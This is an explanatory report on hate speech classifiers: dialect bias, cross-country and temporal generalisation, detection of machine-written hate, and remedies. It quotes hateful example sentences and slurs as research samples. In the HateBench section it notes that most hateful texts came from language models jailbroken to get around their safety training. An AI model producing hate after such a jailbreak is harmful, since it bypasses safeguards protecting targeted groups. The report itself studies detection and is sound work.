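Even a plain statement about oneself can cause a false alarm. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because its training comments often used "gay" as an insult. The obvious remedy seems to be adding harmless sentences about the same groups to the training data, so that a group's name no longer predicts the label.

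*On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. The study used a dataset of tweets about women, Jews, Muslims and gay people in which the group is always the subject of a negative verb. An invented, harmless example is "Muslims condemn the attack". Of these tweets, 57% are abusive, so a classifier that flagged every mention of a group would be wrong about the other 43%. But the sentences all share the same structure. Parent and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on them and tested each on tweets with more varied sentences. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

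| Classifier | Tested on the same pattern | Tested on varied tweets | Varied tweets, after adding some to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.743 | 0.532 | 0.645 |
| Random forest | 0.706 | 0.513 | 0.712 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.736 | 0.586 | 0.714 |

The scores fell by 15 to 21 points. New target groups explain only part of the drop, since the classifiers also did much worse on varied tweets about the original four groups. Adding a fifth of the varied dataset, roughly 160 tweets, recovered between 11 and 20 points. Parent and colleagues didn't count false alarms on neutral mentions separately. A pretrained language model might also cope better with new sentence structures. Still, a model trained on 500 harmless sentences of the form "I am a [group] person" will probably learn little from them beyond that form.

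HatEval has less of this problem for immigrants, because many of its harmless tweets mention migrants or refugees. It contains far fewer harmless mentions of groups that the organisers didn't search for.

### The false alarm to expect from a HatEval model

Many people use "b\*tch" as friendly slang, but most of HatEval's English training tweets containing the word are labeled "hate". Friendly uses are therefore the most predictable false alarms from a model trained on these tweets. The three best English systems in the HatEval competition all flagged one such tweet, about a mother's new shoes.

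None of the dialect studies tested a model trained on HatEval. The closest case is the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which also has a label for sexism. Among tweets containing "b\*tch", it labelled 96% of those in African American English and 94% of the white-aligned ones as sexist.

The word appeared in 1.7% of tweets in the first group and 0.5% in the second. If a HatEval model reacted to the word as strongly as that classifier did, the share of tweets it labeled hateful would be over one percentage point higher for speakers of African American English, even if neither group had written anything hateful. That difference is as large as the usual estimate of the share of all online content that is hate speech. Researchers who used such a model to compare misogyny between communities could mistake a difference in slang for a difference in hostility.

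A filter that ignored every post containing the word would miss a large part of the abuse the model was trained to find, because many of the tweets in HatEval's test set that contain it are hateful.

### What the remedies achieve, and what hate they miss

The quickest remedy is a higher threshold for posts in the dialect that causes the false alarms, but this also lets through more of the abuse in those posts, including abuse between speakers of the dialect. Harris and colleagues mention harassment of Black women and of Black LGBTQ and disabled people from within the Black community. Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed abuse have the same cause, which is that the systems classify messages by their wording instead of by what they do. Changing the threshold leaves that cause in place, so it reduces one error only by increasing the other.

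**Telling annotators about the dialect** changes the labels before a model learns from them. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets in three separate groups. The first group saw only the tweet. The second was told its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the likely race of the author. These are their answers for the tweets in African American English:

| | Could offend someone | Offends the worker personally |
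|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect given | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race given | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The reduction is large for a single extra instruction, though the 3.7-point drop in personal offence with the dialect information could be chance. Sap and colleagues don't report whether the workers also became more lenient towards tweets that really were abusive. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of such methods, warns that information about the author can also reinforce an annotator's prejudices.

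Labels can also be corrected afterwards. The survey describes a method that uses the language model GPT-3 to rewrite a tweet from African American English into white-aligned English. If the rewritten version counts as harmless, the method labels the original harmless too. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that correcting the training data this way reduces the bias more than changing the training method does. But the correction only removes abuse labels, so whenever GPT-3 softens a real insult, the training data lose an example of abuse.

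*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* instead trains the model so that it can't use signs of the dialect. It reports fewer false alarms on African American English with little loss in hate detection. But the labels used to measure that loss came from annotators who may have had the same bias. Some of the loss could therefore come from tweets where the model was right and the label was wrong, and the small figure could also hide abuse in the dialect that the model missed.

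**Adding harmless examples** works when a model has seen a word mostly in abuse. Sabadin and colleagues note that the models in HateCheck handled swearing for emphasis almost perfectly, presumably because harmless swearing is common in training data, while affectionate uses of slurs are rare. But a model can overcorrect and miss hateful uses. The BERT model trained on Davidson's data classified HateCheck's friendly uses of "b\*tch" as harmless but missed more than half of the hateful cases about women. New harmless examples should therefore be paired with hateful ones that use the same word.

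**Information about the author** should help most with reclaimed slurs, since whether a slur is harmful often depends on who uses it. Dorn and colleagues gave three language models four worked examples and information on whether the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The table compares the results with and without these additions.

| Model | Precision, author in the group | Recall, author in the group | Recall, author outside the group |
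|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 → 0.31 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.49 |

Every model raised fewer false alarms, but GPT-3.5 went from missing 36% of the harmful posts by outsiders to missing 47%, and Mistral missed most of the harmful posts by group members. LLaMA 2 improved the most overall, but 60% of the group members' posts it flagged were still harmless.

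Real platforms rarely know who belongs to a group. MultiPRIDE let teams use users' profile descriptions in Italian and Spanish, but more than half of the systems did worse with them than without, and the largest gain was about three points. Some teams blamed uninformative profiles, such as "Music lover". One team, AIWizards, trained a separate model to estimate how likely a user was to be LGBTQ+, and its systems scored below the organisers' baseline in both languages. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) say that this model is not meant to identify or expose anyone as LGBTQ+. A platform that built such a model would put its users at risk for no demonstrated benefit, and an abuser could fool it with a false profile.

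**Involving the affected communities** is the best way to learn which uses do harm. Dorn's annotators agreed on 83% of the texts when they imagined an author from the group. Such involvement is uncommon. *Stronger Together* (Wong, 2025) cites a review that criticised 48 open hate-speech datasets for their lack of engagement with the people they concern.

Recruiting annotators by identity or conviction is not enough, though. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled Waseem's dataset, and the classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in African American English as sexist twice as often. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of posts in the dialect. Knowing how a community talks is a more useful qualification, and annotators can show it on a few test posts before they start.

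Most of these remedies require retraining, but someone who has downloaded a finished model can still have people who know the dialect read the posts where a friendly use is likely. If 1.7% of 100,000 posts contain "b\*tch", they would have 1,700 posts to read, which would take about three hours at the speed of Wei and colleagues' annotator. If they read all of these posts and not only the flagged ones, they can remove the false alarms on that word and also catch hateful uses that the model missed.

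## Use in other countries, periods and kinds of text

Most of HatEval's English tweets date from the summer of 2018, and many are about American politics. People who use a model trained on them usually want to score other text, such as tweets from Lagos, last month's Reddit threads or a chatbot's answers. Both the wording and the prevalence of hate differ between collections, and either difference can lower a classifier's measured performance. Better training data can help only with the difference in wording.

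### One random day on Twitter

The most thorough test of hate classifiers on ordinary tweets is *HateDay*. It started with the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. It left out retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

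Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label stood. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets were plainly neutral and so easy to agree on. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones.

These annotators also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate. In the German sample, 1.0% of tweets were labelled hateful, and 66% of those were attacks of this kind. Under a definition that excludes such attacks, as HatEval's does, the share of hateful tweets in the German sample would be about 0.3%.

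The researchers measured the classifiers by average precision. This means sorting the tweets by hate score, going down the list, and noting the precision at each hateful tweet. If the only two hateful tweets are in places 1 and 4, precision is 100% at the first and 50% at the second, so average precision is 75%. Across all models, languages and countries, the mean was 9.4% on the random tweets, against 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, the set of short test sentences. These are the results for English:

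| Average precision, % | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 52.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| pysentimiento's BERTweet model | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| DeHateBERT | 48.7 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Facebook's RoBERTa hate model | 55.3 | 98.7 | 4.2 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion weights | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 47.2 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
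| IMSyPP's English model | 21.7 | 65.9 | 0.6 |

The researchers tested only the five English hate models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2024, plus Perspective and two general language models, so no Cardiff model is included. The most similar one is pysentimiento's, which was also trained on HatEval and which Birhane and colleagues used to audit LAION captions. It did best of the five, but its score of 9.0% is poor for any practical purpose, and with a margin of error of 3.9 points, its lead over DeHateBERT could be chance.

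The scoring method may partly explain why the two general models did badly. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allows only four scores, so many tweets tie in the ranking.

Much of the drop from 87% to 9% follows from how rare hate is in the random tweets. A program that put texts in random order would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful texts, which is 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.4% in the random English tweets. The pysentimiento model's 9.0% on the random tweets is therefore more than 20 times what chance would give, while its 82.2% on HateCheck is only 1.2 times. The researchers conclude that academic tests greatly overestimate performance in real use. That is true for a moderator, who has to work through all the false alarms in the list. But the lower average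 precision doesn't mean that the models are worse at telling a hateful tweet from a harmless one when given one of each.

The models' ranking on HateCheck did not match their ranking on the random tweets. Facebook's model scored 98.7% on HateCheck, but on the random tweets it scored less than half as high as pysentimiento.

### Offensive tweets and unfamiliar targets

To see what went wrong, the researchers took the best model for each sample of 20,000 tweets and examined the 50 tweets it scored highest. On average, 32% of these were offensive but not hateful. In English, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even among the highest-scoring tweets. Anyone who scores a new collection can repeat this check in a few minutes by reading the 50 texts with the highest scores.

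Some of the high-scoring neutral tweets mentioned hate without endorsing it, as in "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" Others differed from hateful statements by only a few letters, such as a complaint that "emigration is a catastrophy". A third kind, mostly replies, may have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without the rest of the conversation.

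The hateful tweets that the models missed were often about politics or gender. Political hate made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and hate about gender did in 7. Religious and racial hate usually made up a smaller share. Tweets that had divided the annotators were also more common among the missed tweets, so people also disagree about some of the tweets the models missed.

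Academic datasets have a different mix of targets from the hate speech on Twitter. In two thirds of the samples, political hate was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets for that language or country, while religious hate was less common. The main exception is India, where 41% of the hate was religious, mostly against Muslims, and the Indian datasets cover religion well. Perspective reached an average precision of 42.9% on the Indian tweets, compared with 12.3% on the American ones.

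Across the 12 samples, *HateDay* reports a correlation of 0.76 between performance and how closely the groups targeted in the datasets matched those targeted in reality. Performance had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data. This fits the idea that covering the right groups matters more than collecting more tweets, but twelve samples are too few to prove it. India also had the highest prevalence of hate speech, which by itself raises average precision.

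The Nigerian results are better evidence because they compare two models on the same tweets. Perspective scored 8.6%, and an open model trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%.

### What a classifier from elsewhere misses in Nigeria

To build that model, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (*NAIJAHATE*, 2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets by users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. Four Nigerian annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, then labelled about 36,000 of the tweets, with three people judging each one.

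Roughly 4,000 of these tweets were for training. The team found 1,607 with keywords and the rest by active learning, in which a model helps choose what people label next. In each of 25 rounds, the model scored a large random collection, the annotators labelled 100 tweets from the highest-scoring tenth, and the team retrained the model with the new labels.

The team tested on tweets held back from the training data and on two new sets. One new set combined the tweets that ten models had scored highest, and half of it was hateful. The other was a random sample of almost 30,000 tweets, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful. The table gives average precision on the two new sets.

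| Model | Fine-tuned on | Top-scored tweets, % | Random tweets, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | HateXplain (American posts) | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia (hate against Fulani herdsmen) | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Nothing, only an instruction | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective | Google's own data | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-T | The new Nigerian tweets | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| NaijaXLM-T | The new Nigerian tweets | 89.3 | 33.7 |
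| BERTweet | The new Nigerian tweets | 88.5 | 34.0 |

NaijaXLM-T scored 83.4% on held-back tweets collected in the same way as its training data. This was more than twice its score on random tweets, so testing it only on the held-back tweets would have overstated its performance on random ones.

Comparing models within one column keeps the prevalence the same. XLM-T, Cardiff NLP's multilingual Twitter model, scored 51.8% on the top-scored Nigerian tweets after training on American posts. A random order would get about 50%, so the American training data barely helped the model rank these tweets. The same pretrained model scored 84.5% after training on Nigerian tweets.

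Differences in vocabulary are one reason classifiers fail in other countries. In Hausa, "ya k\*ke" means "how are you", but the second word is spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English. A model trained on HateXplain gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores.

Training on Nigerian tweets isn't enough if they cover only one target. The model trained on hate against Fulani herdsmen reached only 3.3% on the random tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues report that it did badly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. A HatEval model used in Nigeria would have been trained on a narrow range of targets too, and without Nigerian tweets.

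The way researchers find training tweets also affects how well a model works. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the team's search keywords, compared with 7.5% of those in the keyword sample. A model trained only on keyword-search results therefore learns from few examples of the hate that people post without those words. With training sets of equal size, the active-learning tweets consistently produced better models than the keyword tweets.

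### How many tweets people would have to review

In both studies, no threshold gave a precision and a recall above 50% at the same time. A platform that deleted posts automatically would miss at least half of the hate or delete more harmless posts than hateful ones, and might do both. The alternative is to let a model flag posts and have people decide. The share of all posts that they must read is

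share to read = recall × prevalence / precision

In Nigeria, moderators could find 60% of hateful tweets by reading the 1% of tweets with the highest scores. At about 920,000 tweets a day, they would have to read 9,200, which would take about 15 hours at the speed of Wei and colleagues' annotator, who read 600 comments an hour. To find 76%, they would have to read ten times as many tweets.

The one-day sample gives similar results for larger languages. According to *HateDay*, finding more than 80% of the hate would require people to read at least 10% of all tweets. For English that is 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take more than a thousand people eight hours to read at the same speed. With a recall of 80%, a prevalence of 0.4% and a tenth of all tweets to read, the formula gives a precision of 3.2%, so reviewers would see about 30 other tweets for each hateful one. If they read only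 1% of tweets, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most languages and countries.

These figures apply to publicly available models. Platforms also have private models, user reports and information about the accounts involved, so they may need to read fewer posts to find the same share of hate.

### How a classifier ages

A classifier doesn't change after fine-tuning, but people keep inventing new insults and giving old words new meanings. "Gammon" was a kind of ham before it became a political insult, and a classifier trained only on the old meaning will probably miss the insult. The opposite error occurs when a group reclaims a slur and an old classifier keeps flagging it. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes both errors in systems based on word lists, which go out of date as soon as new slurs appear. News events also bring new targets, as the war in Ukraine did,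 and new names that appear in abuse.

According to the literature review in *HALTT* (2026), hate classifiers consistently perform much worse on texts written long before or after their training data. The individual studies are less clear about how much of the drop comes from the time gap itself.

Florio et al. (2020), in *Time of your hate*, studied how well classifiers work on tweets from a different period than their training data, using Italian tweets about immigrants and other minorities. Their work grew out of a website that mapped hate against these groups day by day. The site's classifier was trained on tweets from 2017 and scored tweets from October 2018 onwards. For the study, they trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on tweets from different periods and tested it one month at a time. Its performance was highly sensitive to the time gap between training and test tweets. When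 the training tweets came from a suitable period, AlBERTo did better than an older type of classifier and needed fewer labelled examples.

Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried to measure ageing month by month on Gab, a platform popular with the far right, but only about 170 of the labelled posts in each month were hateful, too few for stable results. Röttger then switched to the related task of predicting which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from, for which there was plenty of data.

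Röttger trained a separate BERT model on each of 36 months of comments to guess which forum a comment came from, and tested each model on all 36 months. In its own month, a model's macro-F1 was on average 5% higher than that of a model trained on the same number of comments from all 36 months. The advantage fell to 1% in the following month, and the single-month models generally fell behind as the gap grew. They also did worse on comments from after their training month than on comments from before it, which is a problem for anyone scoring new posts with an old model. The size of the effect may be different for hate-speech detection.

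Röttger also tested whether more pretraining on unlabelled comments from the right month would help. It made BERT better at guessing hidden words, especially names in the news. "Kavanaugh", for instance, was suddenly common in autumn 2018, when the US Senate was considering him for the Supreme Court, and had almost disappeared a few months later. But for guessing the forum, monthly pretraining was not clearly better than pretraining on comments from the whole period. Learning new names does not necessarily help a model with its task, so recent labelled examples are probably more useful for a hate classifier than recent unlabelled text.

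### A falling score without much ageing

Even large language models appear to be worse at detecting newer hate speech. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from Singapore, written between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts. Most of the other models also got worse at finding hate and better at recognising harmless posts. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older meanings of words.

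But the share of hateful posts in the data changed as well, and the published scores make it possible to work out by how much. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently never labelled anything as hateful. If *q* is the share of harmless posts, the F1 of such a model for the harmless class is

F1 = 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

FLAN-T5-small scored 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%.

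A smaller share of hateful posts lowers the F1 for hate even if a model's error rates stay the same. GPT-4o's two scores for 2017 are consistent with a recall of about 81% and a false-positive rate of about 31%. At the same rates, its F1 for hate in 2022 would have been about 0.64. The actual score was 0.60, so roughly four fifths of the drop would have happened even if the model had not aged. GPT-4o's training data also run to October 2023, so none of these posts postdates its training data. A researcher who wants to measure ageing should keep the hateful share constant across years, or report recall and the false-positive rate separately.

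Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids the problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling", so the labels should have stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its label for 9% of the sentences and Perspective for 3%, while six of the 20 models changed theirs for more than 10%. The experiment shows that unfamiliar words can change a classifier's label, but it doesn't measure how often classifiers miss new slurs, because the coinages were mostly everyday words.

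### Longer texts, replies and captions

Models built for tweets can have trouble with longer texts. The Cardiff model accepts at most 512 tokens, which is fewer than 400 words of ordinary English, and BERTweet accepts only 128 tokens. If a text is longer, the software either stops with an error or cuts off the excess, depending on its settings. If it cuts the text, a threat in the last paragraph of a long forum post has no effect on the score.

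The usual workaround is to split the text into passages, score each one, and keep the highest score. But every passage is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier flags 2% of harmless passages, and its errors in different passages are independent, it will flag at least one passage in 18% of harmless ten-passage texts. Long texts will seem more hateful than short ones just because they are long. A user who compares forum posts with tweets in this way needs a separate threshold for each.

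Much of a reply's meaning is in the post it answers. "They should all be sent back" could be about refugees or a batch of faulty phones. Adding the earlier post to the classifier's input supplies the context but can also cause new errors. If that post is hateful, the classifier may flag a reply that objects to it, because a model trained on single tweets has not been trained to distinguish the two writers.

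Captions differ from tweets because most captions describe a picture and express no opinion about anyone. A text classifier also can't detect when a harmless caption accompanies a hateful picture.

The Singapore posts give one measurement of how tweet-trained models do on Reddit, but it is too doubtful to use as an estimate. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models from Cardiff's later series, fine-tuned for hate detection. Their macro-F1, averaged across the models and the six years, was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for Perspective and 0.71 for GPT-4o. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 0.39, and random guessing would have scored higher still. A score below chance is suspicious because unfamiliar text can make a classifier useless but rarely makes it wrong more often than right. The researchers may have matched the models' labels to the dataset's incorrectly.

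### Text written by language models

Developers also use hate classifiers to check what chatbots write. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They had six language models write about 34 groups, from Christians to disabled people, and labelled the results by hand. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. They ran eight detectors on these texts and on human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the detectors.

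| Detector | All machine-written texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Posts by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

The best detector, TweetHate, comes from Cardiff's TweetNLP. It is probably the newer model rather than the original, since Shen and colleagues say it was trained on several tweet datasets. A classifier trained on tweets therefore did well on machine-written text, and better than it did on posts by people.

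However, the hate in this test was unusually easy to find. The researchers' prompts asked openly for negative statements about a named group, which Shen and colleagues describe as the best case for the detectors. About nine tenths of the hateful texts came from models they had jailbroken, using a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. Text a chatbot produces for ordinary users is unlikely to be so blunt.

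Most detectors did worse on GPT-4's texts, partly because of swearing. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. Detectors therefore confuse offensive language with hate in machine-written text, as they do in tweets.

When Becker and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, TweetHate was again the best detector on the original texts, scoring 0.844, and again did worse on posts by people, scoring 0.663. They also generated new texts with the same prompts and jailbreaks, which GPT-5-mini then labelled. It labelled none of the texts from GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano, as hateful. Mistral-Instruct, an open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts from 1,836 requests. A developer who screens the output of a well-protected model should therefore expect nearly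 every flag to be a false alarm, but even an imperfect detector can be worth using on a poorly protected model.

Hostility is harder to detect when it is fluent and contains no slurs. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) had language models rewrite hateful statements as calm arguments about safety or tradition, keeping the hostile conclusion. Every type of detector they tested, including large language models, did worse on the polite versions. A chatbot can write such arguments as easily as insults, so if a classifier flags few of its answers, that is weak evidence that the chatbot treats every group fairly.

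## Choosing a broader model or a large language model instead

Someone who needs to detect hate against more than HatEval's two target groups has three main options: a small classifier trained on several datasets, one trained on examples that people wrote to fool it, or a large language model that follows a written instruction. All three still treat groups unequally, and large language models often miss hate against women, one of the two groups HatEval covers.

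### Cardiff's model trained on 13 datasets

The simplest replacement is the newer model that Cardiff NLP recommends on the old model's page. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* describes how the group merged 13 datasets, including HatEval, to build it. They kept only English tweets and removed near-duplicates, which left 83,230 tweets, 33% of them hateful.

The datasets had different labels, which the researchers converted to "hate" or "not hate". Labels for a single kind of hate, such as sexism, became "hate". In a dataset of offensive tweets, an insult counted as hate if its target was a group, because the researchers assumed that insults to groups usually concern a protected characteristic. Under this rule, an insult to a football club's fans would also count as hate. Where a dataset included individual annotators' votes, two votes were enough for a label, even if most annotators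 disagreed.

When merging the datasets, the researchers kept each one's "not hate" labels, so a HatEval tweet attacking gay men would stay "not hate" next to similar tweets that another dataset labels "hate". They also seem to have dropped most of the tweets in Thomas Davidson's dataset that are offensive but not hateful, since only 5,451 of its 24,783 tweets remain. Those tweets would have helped the model learn to tell swearing from hate.

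Cardiff NLP released a second version that classifies hate by kind. The table shows how many hateful tweets the merged data contain for each kind, how many of those come from a single dataset, and the best model's F1 score.

| Kind of hate | Hateful tweets | Share from the largest source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism, including hate against immigrants | 8,216 | 45% | 0.729 |
| Sexism | 7,938 | 36% | 0.722 |
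| Other | 2,186 | 93% | 0.588 |
| Disability | 1,438 | 96% | 0.742 |
| Sexual orientation | 1,170 | 44% | 0.769 |
| Religion | 709 | 35% | 0.526 |

Racism and sexism make up three quarters of these tweets, and a quarter of all the tweets come from HatEval alone. The score for disability is probably too high. Nearly all the disability tweets come from one dataset, which contributed no harmless tweets, so the model could score well by recognising that dataset's typical wording.

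Religion has the fewest examples and the lowest score. The small number of examples can't fully explain the low score, because sexual orientation has only 1,170 tweets and the highest score. Yoder and colleagues found that hateful posts often blur religion and race, so the model may be labelling some anti-Muslim tweets as racism. The version with two labels would still flag those tweets as hateful.

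### What the merger improved

Cardiff NLP tested its models on 12 of the datasets and gave each test equal weight. The best model, a RoBERTa pretrained on tweets up to 2021, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.707 after fine-tuning on all the datasets combined. When the researchers fine-tuned it on one dataset at a time, the best average was 0.610, which it reached after fine-tuning on a set of 1,147 tweets labelled for sexism and racism.

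The merged data are both more varied and far larger. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested the same model with a balanced sample of 1,146 tweets from all the datasets. The model scored 0.640, so variety accounts for about three of the ten points. Variety accounts for more with BERTweet, which averaged 0.583 with its best single dataset, 0.686 with a mixed sample of the same size, and 0.701 with 11 times as many tweets.

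These averages depend heavily on one test set, which contains tweets expressing prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. On that set, the model trained on 1,147 tweets scored 0.098 and the model trained on everything scored 0.680. Without this set, the averages would be 0.657 and 0.710, and the gap between them would shrink from 9.7 points to 5.3.

The jump to 0.680 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the merged training data include 2,981 hateful tweets from the same East Asian dataset, so the model was not tested on an unfamiliar group. The training data include only 84 harmless tweets from that dataset, and the test set has only 21. A model could learn from such data to treat any mention of China as a sign of hate, and 21 harmless tweets are too few to reveal this. Zheng and colleagues found a possible sign of this problem in their copy of the model, which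 they trained on nine of the 13 datasets, including the East Asian one. It gave "Asians are selfish" a hate score of 0.795 and "Middle Eastern people are selfish" a score of 0.001.

On HatEval's own test, the 13-dataset model scored only 0.542, while the version trained on 1,147 tweets from elsewhere scored 0.610. Adding HatEval's training tweets to a much larger collection therefore did not solve the problem with that dataset. The 13-dataset model still flagged a harmless tweet that says "Congress should be fired on the spot" and includes a wall hashtag. It did better on friendly slang, where the version that names the kind of hate treated a birthday greeting containing "b\*tch" as harmless. A model trained only on HateXplain had labelled the same greeting as sexism.

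The researchers also collected new tweets posted in 2022 on International Women's Day and on a day against homophobia. The 13-dataset model scored 0.637 on them, and the version trained on the small balanced sample scored 0.706. All five types of classifier did better when trained on a balanced sample than on the full data, which suggests that the released model might have benefited from more balanced training. But one person labelled these tweets and only 20 are hateful, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

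### How well it follows a platform's rules

HateModerate, which Zheng and colleagues built from Facebook's 41 guidelines, tests whether a classifier enforces a platform's rules, something that averages over academic datasets can't show. Student annotators searched existing datasets for hateful examples of each guideline and used GPT-3 to write more where they found too few. Other annotators then checked every example, and a single objection was enough to remove it. The test also includes harmless examples that are deliberately hard to classify.

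Averaged over the guidelines, Cardiff's 13-dataset model got 40% of the examples wrong and OpenAI's moderation model got 29% wrong. A coin toss would get 50% wrong. Facebook sorted its guidelines into four tiers, with the most severe first:

| Tier | Cardiff: hate missed | Cardiff: false alarms | OpenAI: hate missed | OpenAI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: violence, dehumanising comparisons | 38% | 39% | 22% | 31% |
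| 2: contempt, disgust, insults | 37% | 40% | 30% | 24% |
| 3: exclusion from work, politics or society | 57% | 33% | 50% | 27% |
| 4: special rules, such as the ban on conversion therapy | 53% | 36% | 46% | 17% |

Both models missed about half of the hate in the lower two tiers. Much of it is politely worded, such as a post arguing that pregnant women should never get promoted because they will go on maternity leave. The test uses the rules from November 2022, so a current moderator would need to update it before relying on it.

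Training on examples of the rules reduced both kinds of error. When the researchers added half of HateModerate to their copy's training data, the share of hate it missed in the remaining examples fell from 45% to 22%, and false alarms fell from 41% to 34%. OpenAI's model missed 37% of the same hateful examples, but the retrained model had the advantage of training on the same kind of text it was tested on. A platform can give its own classifier that advantage by collecting a hundred or more examples of each of its rules and training on them.

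### Training on texts written to fool the model

Most datasets contain the hate that researchers happened to find. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) instead had people write texts that an existing model got wrong. They started with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 texts from 11 datasets. Twenty trained annotators entered new hateful and harmless texts, saw immediately how the model labelled them, and adjusted their wording to find its weaknesses. The researchers then retrained the model on the new texts and repeated the process, for four rounds in all.

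From the second round on, half of the new texts were minimal edits that reversed the correct label. For example, an annotator could make a hateful sentence harmless by replacing "black people" with "the local council". Such pairs make it harder for a model to rely on single words, because almost all the words appear under both labels. The annotators produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. The definition of hate excludes attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals, so a model trained on these texts is meant to give such attacks low scores.

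The first model mislabelled 49% of the hateful texts and 65% of the harmless ones that annotators wrote to fool it. By the fourth round, the overall error rate had fallen from 55% to 28%, even though the annotators had become better at finding weaknesses. Over the last three rounds, the models mislabelled 46% of subtly hostile texts, compared with 18% of threats.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last one, which had trained on about 25,000 of the new texts. The first model had already trained on nearly half a million ordinary examples, so its problem was clearly not a shortage of data. But HateCheck is not an independent test of these models, because the instructions for the second round named some of the same weaknesses that HateCheck is designed to test, and Vidgen helped to create both. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 near-identical sentences and acknowledge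 the wider risk of overlap.

Results on other tests are weaker. *HateDay* tested Facebook's RoBERTa hate model, which comes from this project, on random English tweets and measured an average precision of only 4.2%. *PersonaHate* compared the adversarially trained model with Cardiff's 13-dataset model on the machine-written texts from *HateBench*, which are in neither model's training data. The adversarially trained model had an F1 score of 0.794, and Cardiff's had 0.827. Adversarial training fixes the weaknesses that annotators think of, and it may be of little help to a user who is classifying ordinary posts.

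### Preparing for groups the model has never seen

No dataset can include every future target. A model could still recognise a new one if it learnt that "should be shot" is a threat whoever the target is. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* found that Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, does not reliably learn this from real posts, even when annotators have marked which words are the threat. The model recognised "should be shot" in a post about lesbians but missed it in a post about Indigenous Australians.

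The researchers tried to break such links with synthetic data. They took groups and hostile phrases from real posts, combined every group with every phrase equally often, and had language models turn the combinations into 364,261 posts. Some of the posts are odd because they say things nobody says about that group. The researchers included these combinations deliberately, so that a model trained on the posts can't use the group to guess what the phrase means.

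Training Gemma on balanced posts worked for recognising threats. It scored 0.761 on balanced posts and 0.730 on real ones. When trained on real posts, it scored 0.738 on similar posts but 0.566 on balanced ones.

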